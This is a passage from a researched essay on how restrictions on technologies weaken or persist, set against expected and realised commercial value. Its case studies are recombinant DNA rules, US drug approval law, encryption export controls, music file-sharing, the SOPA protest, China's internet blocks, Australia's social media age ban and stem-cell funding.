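The best-known safety experiment came too late to prompt that first relaxation, which NIH proposed in 1977 and put into effect in January 1979. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH led a team that put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. The live bacteria did not infect the mice, although purified recombinant DNA sometimes could. Opponents had sued to stop the study, and the court did not rule in NIH's favour until March 1978. The team published its results in March 1979, and they may have helped to justify the relaxations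 of 1980 and 1981.

Fredrickson wrote in his memoir that the Asilomar rules had hampered research into the risks. A restriction that blocks the experiments needed to show whether it is necessary could last a long time, however valuable the technology is. But NIH had the money and the secure laboratories to run the experiments itself.

There was also commercial pressure. Wright cites a *Washington Post* report from November 1976 that drug companies wanted changes to the NIH rules. Wright also cites minutes of meetings between the drug industry's trade association and federal health officials in October 1978, two months before the first relaxation, and in May 1979. The broadest exemptions came in 1980 and 1981, when investors were most excited. In Britain, where trade unionists sat on the government's advisory committee, policy differed from American policy until about 1978. Fear of losing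 out to other countries then helped overcome the unions' doubts, and the two countries' policies converged.

Neither explanation accounts for how soon the revision began. NIH's committee started rewriting the guidelines in January 1977, before the Falmouth meeting and when Genentech was nine months old. According to Fredrickson, within six months of their release the rules clearly needed revision, and scientists particularly resented needing NIH's approval for every change to a continuing project. Many of these scientists wanted discoveries and careers more than profits, so although they had a lot at stake, little of it was capturable value.

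Wright's thesis can accommodate them because she includes scientists among the interests. But this makes the thesis harder to test, as broad definitions of demand do, because almost any relaxation will then have an interest behind it. The narrower claim that companies' expected profits ended the slowdown fits the years after 1978 much better than the years before.

Several other facts fit both explanations. NIH relaxed the rules furthest for K-12, which scientists had studied closely, but K-12 was also the strain most of them wanted to use. The governments of many industrialized countries loosened their rules at about the same time, and they may have relied on the same evidence or feared the same competitors.

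Commercial demand and lower perceived risk could both explain why the committee relaxed the limit on large volumes. Companies were the main users who needed to exceed the limit, and the committee let them do so once they were ready to scale up, which suggests that their plans affected the timing. But if K-12 could not spread in people, a spill of 1,000 litres was also less worrying than it had seemed in 1975. The committee reviewed companies' proposals one at a time, so it was still exercising some caution.

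At the height of the commercial excitement, the committee also declined to make the guidelines voluntary. In April 1981 it discussed a proposal from Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, an organizer of Asilomar, to turn them into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group objected, and in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. This is some evidence that business could not get whatever it wanted, though the K-12 exemption had already removed most of the burden.

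The evidence probably explains the content of the first relaxation better than commercial pressure does. Expected profits may have done more to speed up later relaxations and make governments reluctant to keep rules that their competitors were dropping. The rules also had no rich defenders. Environmental groups, local activists and some scientists wanted strict controls, but no established industry depended on them the way small American banks had depended on limits on branches. Lilly was the most likely company to defend the rules, because its animal insulin faced a new rival, but it had bought into that rival.

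The safety evidence and commercial interest both favored relaxing the rules, so this case cannot show which would have mattered more if they had conflicted. If the mice in the polyoma experiment had fallen ill, NIH would have had to choose between acting on an alarming result and supporting a promising industry.

### How much time the rules cost

In his December 2000 foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, Walters, who served three terms on the NIH committee, estimated that Asilomar and the committee had probably set recombinant DNA research back by "2 or 3 years at the most". He gave no calculation, and he may have been inclined to think the delay was short because he had helped to run the system and admired it.

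The dates make his figure plausible. The pause lasted seven months and the original NIH guidelines were in force for another 30 months, about three years in total, during which much of the research continued under the rules. Walters mainly blamed the delay on the lack of a clear procedure for revising the 1976 guidelines. NIH added one in the 1978 version, then relaxed the guidelines three times in less than three years.

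By about 1982, local institutions were handling what little oversight remained. That was eight years after the pause began, so the slowdown was not lasting by the ten-year test. It also ended even though animal insulin was a close substitute for engineered insulin, so insulin alone would not have led Barnett and colleagues to expect the restrictions to fail. They could reply that the technique promised far more than insulin, including medicines that no animal could supply.

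Delays also varied widely between projects, which an average for the whole field does not show. A group that needed a P4 laboratory could lose years waiting for one, while someone working with bacterial genes might lose only a few months. Genentech, which had designed its project around the rules, made human insulin in bacteria three months before NIH first relaxed them.

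## Pharmaceuticals: an industry that grew under strict rules

The rules on selling medicines have lasted much longer than the rules on recombinant DNA research. The US Congress tightened them in 1962, when Americans were already spending about $2 billion a year on prescription drugs. The main requirements of the 1962 law are still in force.

### What the 1962 law changed

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in many countries prescribed from the late 1950s, often for morning sickness. When the Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States, FDA official Frances Kelsey distrusted the company's safety data and kept asking for more. By late 1961 the drug was known to cause severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application, as Global Health NOW recounts.

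The FDA was still reviewing thalidomide at the time of the disaster, though people often say it had rejected the drug. The Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* (2024) sees no reason to think that the agency would have turned the drug down in the end. It also cites two drug researchers who believed that the 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments would not have kept thalidomide off the market either. The law mainly added a requirement to prove that a drug works, whereas thalidomide's problem was safety. But the disaster gave Congress a reason to act, and both houses passed the amendments unanimously in October 1962.

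| | Under the 1938 law | After 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| What a company had to show | The drug was safe | The drug was safe, and well-controlled studies showed that it worked |
| Before testing a drug on people | The company did not have to send the FDA a plan | The company had to send the FDA its animal results and a plan for the human trials |
| If the FDA took no action | The company could start selling after 60 days | The company had to keep waiting |

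The last change let officials hold up a drug by doing nothing, whereas the old law had required them to object in time or ask for more data, as Kelsey did.

### How many drugs the law prevented

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known estimate of the law's cost in 1973. He counted new chemical entities, drugs with an active ingredient not sold before. Companies introduced about 42 a year between 1951 and 1962, but 16 a year between 1963 and 1970.

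To estimate how much of this fall the law caused, Peltzman used a demand-pull model based on Schmookler's work. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) describe the method in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs followed earlier changes in measures of demand, such as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then used later demand to predict how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the law. His estimate of the law's effect was the gap between this prediction and the actual number, and he concluded that the law explained the entire fall.

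Under this method, any fall in the number of new drugs after 1962 that a change in demand doesn't explain counts as an effect of the law. Critics also object that the fall began before the law. Peltzman's averages rise from 39 new drugs a year in 1951–54 to 44 in 1959–62, but a four-year average can hide a drop in the final year. Grabowski and colleagues counted 93 new drugs in 1962–66, and Peltzman's average for 1963–66 implies about 68. If the two counts are comparable, companies introduced only about 25 in 1962, compared with 47 a year in 1957–61. President Kennedy did not sign the law until October 1962, so something else had probably already reduced the number.

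The thalidomide disaster itself is one possible explanation for the slowdown. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that after it, doctors would be slower to prescribe new drugs and companies slower to risk their reputations on them, even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Others thought researchers had used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s, or that better methods of detecting side effects would have made testing more expensive anyway.

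The FDA first responded that only unimportant drugs had disappeared. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said in 1974 that the number of truly important new drugs had been fairly stable for 22 years. Peltzman had checked whether the law had mainly removed drugs that did not work. He used the judgements of hospitals, state welfare programmes' expert panels and the American Medical Association's drug council, which suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective both before and after 1962.

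Sales figures from Grabowski and colleagues also count against the FDA's response.

| Years | New drugs introduced | Their share of prescription drug sales | Total sales implied for the final year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–61 | 233 | 20.0% | $2.0 billion |
| 1962–66 | 93 | 8.6% | $2.9 billion |
| 1967–71 | 76 | 5.5% | $4.4 billion |

The average new drug had about 0.09% of sales in the first two periods and 0.07% in the third. That share should have risen if companies had dropped only the worthless drugs. Sales are an imperfect measure of medical importance, because a very good drug for a rare disease may sell little. The industry's total sales (last column, derived from the average sales of each new drug) more than doubled in ten years, before allowing for inflation, while the number of new drugs fell by two-thirds.

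A comparison with Britain partly tests the other explanations. Britain began reviewing the safety of drugs before sale in 1963 but did not require formal proof that they worked until 1971. The number of new drugs fell there too, which Schmidt took as a sign that good ideas were running out everywhere. Grabowski and colleagues replied that many drugs sold in Britain came from American laboratories, and that a drop in these explained much of the British fall. They found no clear effect of the 1963 rules on the number of drugs British companies discovered per pound spent on research, though with only eleven years of data they could have missed a modest one.

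The economist Martin Baily tried to separate the effect of the law from that of the shortage of ideas, and his estimates imply that the law nearly quadrupled the research spending needed for each new drug. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the effect of the law remained, but the shortage of ideas no longer had a detectable effect. The law therefore probably caused much of the fall, though Peltzman's claim that it caused all of it is too strong.

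### What patients and companies changed

Hardly anyone campaigned for Peltzman's missing drugs, because patients could not ask for medicines that nobody had developed. Many people with AIDS, by contrast, knew which drugs were in trials or awaiting approval, and they expected to die before the FDA reached a decision. In October 1988 the activist group ACT UP protested at the agency's headquarters to demand faster access.

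In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval for drugs against serious diseases. It lets a company win approval based on a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For an HIV drug, this might be the number of immune cells in the blood, which changes long before a trial can show how many deaths the drug prevents. The company gathers the remaining evidence after it starts selling the drug.

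The other complaint was that the FDA's own reviews were too slow. They took about two and a half years on average between 1980 and 1992, according to Olson (2002), who says AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies pressed for change. This led to the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, under which companies pay the FDA to review their drugs. According to the trade association BIO (2026), the industry's terms were that the fees be reasonable, that the FDA spend them only on improving reviews, and that it commit to targets for finishing reviews. Congress has since renewed the arrangement six times.

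Reviews became much faster. FDA figures show that the median approval time fell from 22 months in 1992 to less than 12 in 1999. For priority drugs, *Median Approval Times* shows a drop from over 13 months in 1993 to six in 1999. Some of this might have happened without the fees. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues found in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that approval times fell from 24.2 to 14.2 months between 1991 and 2002. They attributed about two-thirds of that drop, or six to seven months, to the fee laws.

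Patients gained less than these figures suggest. The review is only the last step of a process that took more than a decade on average, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress. *Measuring the Pace of New Drug Development in the User Fee ERA* (2000) found that the total time a new drug took to reach the market had barely changed. The fees shortened the review, but companies still had to run years of trials before it.

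### Thalidomide returns

Doctors in other countries kept using thalidomide to treat a painful complication of leprosy. In the 1990s the American company Celgene applied to sell it for this purpose in the United States. In controlled trials, skin lesions improved in at least 70% of patients on thalidomide, compared with about 25% of those on a placebo.

The FDA told Celgene that approval of thalidomide would depend as much on how the company controlled distribution as on the science, according to Strickland in BioWorld. Celgene had also spent years working on what its spokesman called "the political market". The company designed a programme to keep the drug away from pregnant women, under which only registered doctors could prescribe it. The FDA approved thalidomide in July 1998. Pharmafile reports that the drug received accelerated approval in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

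Celgene made larger profits from Revlimid and Pomalyst, two derivatives of thalidomide, than from thalidomide itself, which it sold as Thalomid. In 2015 the three drugs brought in $6.97 billion, more than 75% of the company's revenue, according to BioSpace's *Celgene’s Once-Nightmare Drug Turned Blockbuster Returns*.

Thalidomide stayed off the American market for nearly 37 years after Merrell withdrew its application, partly because of the law and partly because, for much of that time, no company had a use for the drug that seemed worth the cost of applying. Celgene eventually won approval by accepting stricter conditions than most drugs face. It made billions of dollars in sales under those conditions, but only after approval, so the sales could not have forced the FDA's decision.

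### Looser evidence rules in 2026

The FDA long read the 1962 law as normally requiring two successful trials. Since 1997 it has had explicit authority to accept one trial with supporting evidence, and it has used that authority often. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 approvals most often relied on one study.

In February 2026 the FDA made one pivotal trial its default for approval. Prasad and Makary (2026) announced the change in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, while Makary was FDA commissioner and Prasad ran the agency's centre for vaccines and other biological products. They argued that researchers now understand much better how drugs work, so a second trial is only one of several ways to confirm a result. They also expected the change to bring lower costs, faster approvals and a surge in drug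 development.

The second trial guarded against luck. By the usual standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial and only a 0.06% chance of passing two (0.025 × 0.025). Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and a working drug passes each trial 90% of the time. With one trial, about 90 working drugs and 22 useless ones pass, so about a fifth of the drugs that pass are useless. With two trials, about 81 working drugs pass, along with probably no more than one useless drug. Dropping the second trial lets about nine more working drugs pass, but regulators then have to use the supporting evidence to screen out about 22 useless ones.

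FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance issued in June, explains how companies can use the one-trial route. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the usual statistical threshold may be too weak for a single trial if the drug seemed unlikely to work beforehand, while a looser one may be acceptable if other evidence is strong. The law firm also notes that the draft does not change the legal standard.

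Former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). The draft is not binding, and the agency's leadership has been unstable. Makary resigned in May, and by December the FDA had its second acting commissioner since his resignation (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

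### Why the money did not end the requirement

Medicines count against the simple claim that value gradually removes restrictions, because capturable value was high in 1962 and the slowdown is still in force. Since then, demand has led to faster reviews, special routes for urgent drugs and changes in how much evidence companies need, but not to repeal. The case does little to weaken Barnett and colleagues' narrower claim, because a new medicine rarely gives a country a quick and overwhelming advantage over others.

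Economists made a case for loosening the law, but the political scientist David Seidman wrote in 1977 that policymakers had given it an "exceedingly chilly" reception. Officials knew the public would blame them for another drug disaster like thalidomide.

The companies with the most money to spend on lobbying also had mixed interests. A single large trial costs an estimated $30 million to $150 million, according to Prasad and Makary. An established company can bear this expense more easily than a new competitor, so drug rules can protect the companies they burden. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2021) found that when the FDA made it easier to sell generic copies from 2017, many more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. His model suggests that this discouraged the development of new drugs, though consumers gained more from the competition than they lost. Makers of original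 drugs thus had a financial reason to want strict rules for generics, even while they paid for faster reviews of their own products.

Proof may also be part of what buyers pay for. If doctors did become warier of new drugs after thalidomide, as Lebergott argued, a company with a convincing trial had an advantage over one without. Abolishing the trial requirement would have saved that company money but might also have made its drugs harder to sell. Investors also seem to want predictable rules. When the FDA published a new plan for reviewing rare-disease drugs in October 2026, an analyst quoted in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) welcomed the prospect that approvals would be less of a "guessing game".

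## The internet: restrictions met by a large body of users

Internet users can often get around a restriction in minutes and at no cost, whereas few patients could make a new drug at home if regulators kept it off the market. A law restricting internet use can therefore stay in force while hardly anyone obeys it. Users who get around a restriction, as Genentech did with its synthetic gene, also have little reason to campaign for its repeal.

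### Encryption exports

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Armies, spies and diplomats were its main users during the Cold War, and the US government treated encryption products as munitions. Americans could use any encryption in the United States, but companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, helped decide which companies got one.

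From 1992, software companies could get quick permission to export products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French graduate student with about 120 workstations took eight days to find the key to a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser. The American version used 128-bit keys, which have about 300 trillion trillion times as many possible values.

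Export controls on encryption mattered much more once companies wanted to sell software worldwide and take credit card numbers online. Companies had to maintain one version with strong encryption and another with weak encryption, or sell everyone the weak one. At Congress's request, the National Research Council studied encryption policy and published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). According to Tech Monitor, one of its main findings was that the controls were damaging the American information technology industry. The council also warned that lifting them would not guarantee sales abroad, since customers take time to build new products into their systems.

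The licensing figures show only part of the cost. In the 1999 fiscal year the government approved 1,517 applications worth about $3.7 billion and refused only 20, worth about $13 million. These figures leave out products that companies had weakened to qualify and sales that companies never applied to make. Foreign buyers had many other suppliers by then. An industry-sponsored study in 1999 counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

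People had been evading the controls for years. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters later published its source code as a book, took it to Europe and scanned it into computers. According to *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history of the dispute, in the early 1990s the controls were already becoming less effective at stopping the spread of cryptography.

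The government also faced a challenge in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled 2–1 that the licensing rules violated free speech. The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the ruling before it took effect, but officials could no longer be confident of winning.

Officials first offered looser export controls in exchange for access to encrypted messages. Under a scheme called key escrow, a government-certified third party would keep a copy of every key. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes overwhelming evidence against such schemes by 1997, on grounds of privacy, security and cost. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the government then loosened the controls in steps. It made early exceptions for banks.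 In 1998 it loosened controls on 56-bit products generally, and on stronger products for insurers and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. In January 2000 it let companies export products with keys of any length to most buyers after a technical review.

The order of these exceptions suggests that commercial demand mattered, because customers with an obvious business need got strong encryption first. By 1999 more than half the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls. Diffie and Landau wrote in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) that industry saw the new rules as a victory after a long struggle with the government. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that had wanted the change. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001), the new rules satisfied industry more than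 they satisfied privacy groups, who still worried about government surveillance.

Some of the burden remained. eWeek's *Crypto Headache* reported that reviews usually took at least a month, and more often three or four, and that legal fees often came to $10,000 per product. That might deter a small company, though it would be trivial for a large one.

Whether this slowdown counts as lasting depends on when it began. The controls on encryption lasted for decades while few businesses needed it, and officials relaxed them about five years after online shopping began. This timing supports the claim that commercial value helps predict whether a slowdown lasts. But the spread of foreign products had also made the controls less useful to the intelligence agencies, so officials gave up less by relaxing them in 2000 than they would have in 1990.

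### Music sharing after Napster

Copyright law forbids people to copy and distribute most recorded music without permission. From June 1999, Napster's software let them do it anyway. Its servers kept a list of the songs on each user's computer, and the songs travelled directly between users. About 26 million people used Napster in February 2001.

Record companies had sued Napster in December 1999, and its central list made it an easy target. In 2001 federal courts ordered Napster to keep copyrighted songs off the list. Napster shut down that July and filed for bankruptcy the next year. Users moved to Kazaa, Gnutella and later BitTorrent, which did not depend on one company's servers. The record companies took legal action against about 35,000 individuals between 2003 and 2008, and in 2005 they won a Supreme Court case against another file-sharing company, Grokster.

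File-sharing continued even though the company had failed and the law had survived. American revenue from recorded music fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in the mid-2010s, although economists disagree about how much of the decline was due to file-sharing. The industry eventually recovered by licensing services that were as convenient as piracy. Apple began selling single songs for 99 cents in 2003, and Spotify, which reached the United States in 2011, offered a large catalogue for a monthly fee or for free with advertisements. By 2023 American revenue was $17.1 billion, 84% of it from streaming.

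Napster was enormously valuable to consumers, but the company earned almost nothing, whereas the record companies had billions of dollars to protect. This helps to explain why the law held. Users also had no need to change the law, because they could evade it. Free riding weakens lobbying but not evasion, since someone who downloads a song gets the benefit at once. Mass evasion then gave the record companies a reason to sell music in the form people wanted.

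### The protest against SOPA and PIPA

In 2011, film studios and record companies asked Congress for stronger tools against foreign piracy sites. The House's Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the Senate's PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) would have let courts order payment companies, advertising networks and search engines to cut off such sites. As first drafted, the bills would also have made internet providers block the sites. Opponents feared that the bills would harm lawful sites too.

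On 18 January 2012 the English-language Wikipedia replaced its articles with a protest page for 24 hours. Visitors loaded the page more than 162 million times, and over 8 million used it to look up their representatives' contact details. More than 7 million people signed Google's petition, and organisers counted about 115,000 participating websites. According to the news organisation ProPublica, support for the bills in Congress fell from 80 members before the protest to 65 a day later, while opposition rose from 31 to 101. Congressional leaders shelved both bills on 20 January.

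The first of those figures counts page views rather than people, and nobody knows how many of the 8 million went on to call or write. Both sides also had money at stake, since Google and other internet companies would have borne some of the cost of the new rules. But those companies had been objecting for months, and the number of members of Congress on each side changed most sharply when the companies' users joined in.

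The users were defending services they already relied on, and people tend to fight harder to keep such services than to get a product they have only been promised. They were also blocking a new restriction, not removing old ones. The day after the protest, American prosecutors used existing law to shut down Megaupload, one of the largest file-hosting sites in the world.

### China's blocked sites

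The Chinese government filters traffic where the country's networks connect to the rest of the world. The filters can return a false address for a forbidden site, drop traffic to it, or cut a connection that contains forbidden terms. The government blocked YouTube, Facebook and Twitter in 2009 and still blocks them 17 years later.

China is the clearest internet case against the simple claim. It had 384 million internet users at the end of 2009 and now has more than 1.1 billion, so the value companies could capture was high from the start. Foreign companies have wanted that market enough to consider meeting the government's terms. Google, for example, worked on a censored search engine for China but had abandoned it by 2019.

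The restriction has lasted partly because Chinese companies serve the same demand. People in China search with Baidu, send messages and pay bills with WeChat, and watch short videos on Douyin. These companies have to censor what their users post, but the blocks also protect them from their strongest foreign competitors. The Chinese companies are in much the same position as the small American banks that defended limits on branches. The blocks hold back certain foreign companies and uncensored information, but the internet itself has grown enormously.

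People can get past the filters with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through an encrypted link to a server elsewhere. In an experiment published in 2019, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to an evasion tool for 18 months. Nearly half did not use it, and free access alone did not lead students to read foreign news. When the researchers also gave some students a temporary incentive to visit foreign news sites, those students kept reading them after the incentive ended. This suggests that consumers place a low value on the blocked sites partly because people who have never used them don't know what they offer.

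Foreign companies also earn money from China despite the blocks. Meta, which owns Facebook, received about $18 billion in 2024 from advertisers based in China, many of them selling to customers abroad. That was 11% of its revenue, some of which it could lose in a confrontation with China.

The internet's history does not contradict Barnett and colleagues' narrower claim, which exempts technologies with close substitutes. But politics may matter as much as substitutes do. Chinese users could not have organised a protest like that of January 2012, and no Chinese court would have heard a case like Bernstein's.

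### Age limits on social media

In December 2025 Australia became the first country to ban under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms. The ban covers ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Companies that fail to take "reasonable steps" to keep children out face fines of up to A$49.5 million, while children and parents face no penalty. The ban is too recent for the ten-year test, but researchers have tracked people's responses to it unusually closely.

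Platforms removed about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, an announcement from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. This early count doesn't show how many children stopped using the platforms, because a child can have several accounts, open new ones, or watch videos without one.

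Surveys show a much smaller change. eSafety (2026) compared children's answers from before the ban with answers from about three months into it. The follow-up covered 803 children aged 10 to 15, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) had no survey from before the ban, so it compared 14- and 15-year-olds with Australians aged 16 to 18, whom the ban does not cover.

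| Survey | Measure | Without the ban | Under the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety, ages 10–15 | Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| eSafety, ages 10–15 | Used a restricted platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Bursztyn and colleagues, ages 14–15 | Used a banned platform in the past week | 87.1% (ages 16–18) | 63.8% |

The last row implies that about 27% of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying (1 − 63.8 ÷ 87.1). The comparison may overstate compliance because use rises with age among older teenagers. The paper's updated version, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (2026), reports that compliance fell to about 5% two months later. Bursztyn runs a company that makes digital wellness tools, and Duckworth advises it, but other surveys from the same months also found that most children had stayed on the platforms.

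Evasion took little skill. In Bursztyn and colleagues' survey, 64% of 14- and 15-year-olds had not lost an account. The most common workarounds were lying when a platform asked for an age (57%), giving a false birthdate when signing up (44%) and using a relative's account (42%). VPNs were less common (30%), and the survey also asked about methods that teenagers had only seen others use. Perrino (2026) notes in *The World’s Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* that the regulator found just 7% of children said they had used a VPN to get past the restrictions.

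The platforms had done little to make it harder for users to lie about their age. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Australia’s under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* that testers opened 50 accounts with a declared age of 16, and nine of the ten platforms never asked for proof. Platforms have a reason to enforce the ban loosely, because strict enforcement loses them young users and they face a penalty only if the regulator can prove in court that their steps were not reasonable.

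The Australian government is trying to strengthen enforcement of its social media age ban, which suggests that commercial value is not weakening the law itself. In June it moved to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and give the regulator more power to demand evidence, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). By October it was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Social media ban*. The most serious threat to the ban is a High Court challenge by Reddit and a Sydney rights group, who argue that it violates an implied constitutional freedom of political communication. The court heard the case in early November, and the verdict was expected to take months, according to Newsday's *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed to protect* (2026).

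Other governments have followed Australia despite the evidence of evasion. In October Perrino counted more than 60 countries formally exploring restrictions and seven that had put bans into effect. In June Britain announced plans for an under-16 ban (ABC News, *The UK is banning children's social media use*, 2026). In September the European Union proposed banning under-13s and allowing only limited, supervised use until 15 (Ayobami, *Countries move to ban social media for children*, 2026). The companies have resisted with some success. Malaysia postponed its ban from June 2026 to January 2027 after platforms declined to carry out its identity checks. Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have ruled out or opposed full bans.

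The people who most want these accounts are too young to vote, while many of their parents support the limits. In the SOPA protest, by contrast, adult users could pressure politicians directly. The limits are also easy to evade, so young users have much less reason to protest. The laws could therefore last a long time without greatly reducing the number of children who use social media.

Stricter age checks could change this, because much of a platform's value to teenagers is the company of their friends. On average, the 14- and 15-year-olds in Bursztyn and colleagues' survey said that 68% of their peers would have to comply before they would. They also saw teenagers who complied as less popular. eSafety's survey showed a small sign of movement the other way, as the share of children who felt they were missing out by not having social media fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. If enforcement pushed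 compliance past the level teenagers say they need, the platforms would be worth less to those who remained, and the demand that now undermines the ban would shrink.

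## Expected profits compared with profits already earned

NIH dropped most of its recombinant DNA rules before anyone could buy a medicine made with the technique, whereas the people who stopped SOPA were defending websites they used every day. Evidently, either expected value or value people already get from a technology can defeat a restriction. A government that wants a restriction to last needs to know which is harder to resist, because that affects when it should act.

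Most historical cases involve both expected profits and profits already earned, since a firm with a successful product also expects to sell more of it. The two are easier to separate in the cases of embryonic stem-cell research and ride-hailing. Stem-cell research had forecasts of huge profits but no products when the US government limited its funding. Ride-hailing companies had passengers, but not yet profits, when American cities decided how to respond to them.

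### How forecasts recruit support

The sociology of expectations is the study of how forecasts affect technology. In their 2006 editorial *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, Borup, Brown and colleagues argued that expectations attract interest, guide research and encourage investment. A forecast can therefore help bring about what it predicts.

*Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) describes how promises about a technology can turn into requirements. For example, a chemist might say that a new hull coating could cut ships' fuel use by a tenth. A ministry adopts the figure as a target, a laboratory gets a budget to meet it, and 30 people have jobs that depend on it. More money follows if the early results are good, but if they are poor, the chemist can revise the promise and ask for more time.

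*A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) pointed out that forecasts matter most before there is a product, because investors then have to keep paying for something with no demonstrated use. The lack of a product also gives forecasts some advantages in a dispute over a restriction. No customer has had a bad experience, officials can't easily prove the forecast wrong, and governments and firms that believe it will worry about a rival getting there first. The paper cites Michael Mulkay's study of parliamentary debates about embryology, in which appeals to hope seemed almost impossible to attack.

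Even a technology's failure may not settle whether it could have been profitable. According to *Democracy versus innovation* (Pesch, 2019), promoters of a disappointing technology tend to blame too little money, too much legislation or a society that was not ready. A restriction makes this excuse more believable, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the restriction.

### Stem cells: a restriction on a promise

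In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. Researchers hoped to use them to replace tissue that disease had destroyed. But obtaining the cells meant destroying a human embryo, which many Americans thought was wrong. Congress had barred federal funding for such work in 1995, so Thomson used money from the biotechnology company Geron.

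In August 2001 President George W. Bush largely ruled out federal funding for research on new embryonic stem-cell lines (Medical Xpress, 2019). A line is a population of dividing cells that all come from one embryo. Researchers could get federal money to study existing lines. They could study new ones with private money, but they needed separate laboratories, staff and equipment to do so. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute told The Scientist that he was limiting his work in the field because of this burden (*Bush and Science at Loggerheads*).

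Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much the policy slowed American research. They counted the later papers that cited the most important stem-cell papers from before the limit and, for comparison, did the same for RNA interference, another new field of biology that the policy did not affect. American stem-cell research fell 35–40% below the level expected without the limit, mostly between 2001 and 2003. It then recovered between 2004 and 2007, thanks to researchers at elite universities and those with foreign collaborators. Citations are a rough measure of research, but the pattern suggests that scientists with good connections could work around the limit.

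The policy was also less restrictive than its reputation. It enabled the first federal funding for this research, as Furman and colleagues noted in an earlier version of the paper. The slowdown was relative to the broader funding that NIH had been about to offer when Bush took office.

The largest way around the limit was public money from California. In November 2004, 59% of the state's voters approved Proposition 71, which authorized $3 billion for stem-cell research. A property developer whose son had an incurable illness led the campaign, according to the *San Francisco Chronicle* investigation *Lofty promises, limited results* (Allday and Palomino, 2018). A National Academies review noted that the organizers also wanted to strengthen the state's biotechnology industry and create well-paid jobs.

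The campaign made unusually specific promises. The royalty forecast appears in Capitol Weekly's *Stem cell's shell game?* (2005), and most of the other promises appear in passages of the *Chronicle* investigation that BioEdge and the Center for Jobs reproduced.

| What the campaign forecast in 2004 | What had happened by 2018 |
|---|---|
| $537 million to $1.1 billion in royalties for the state, over 35 years | One payment of $190,000 |
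| New, life-changing therapies, possibly within a few years | No federally approved therapy from the research that the state funded |
| Treatments that could benefit nearly half of California's families | None on the market |

The agency's communications director agreed that the advertising had overpromised, according to KQED. But the results did not prove the royalty forecast wrong, because 21 of its 35 years remained. Suppose a voter in 2004 gave large royalties a 50% chance and thought that, if they came, they were equally likely to start in any of the 35 years. After 14 years without them, the voter should have lowered that chance only to 37.5% (0.5 × 21/35, divided by 0.5 × 21/35 + 0.5). Drugs take a long time to develop, so an even smaller reduction might have been reasonable.

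Some of the medical hopes for embryonic stem cells may just have been premature. In a trial the drug company Vertex reported in 2025, 10 of 12 people with severe type 1 diabetes no longer needed insulin a year after receiving cells grown from embryonic stem cells.

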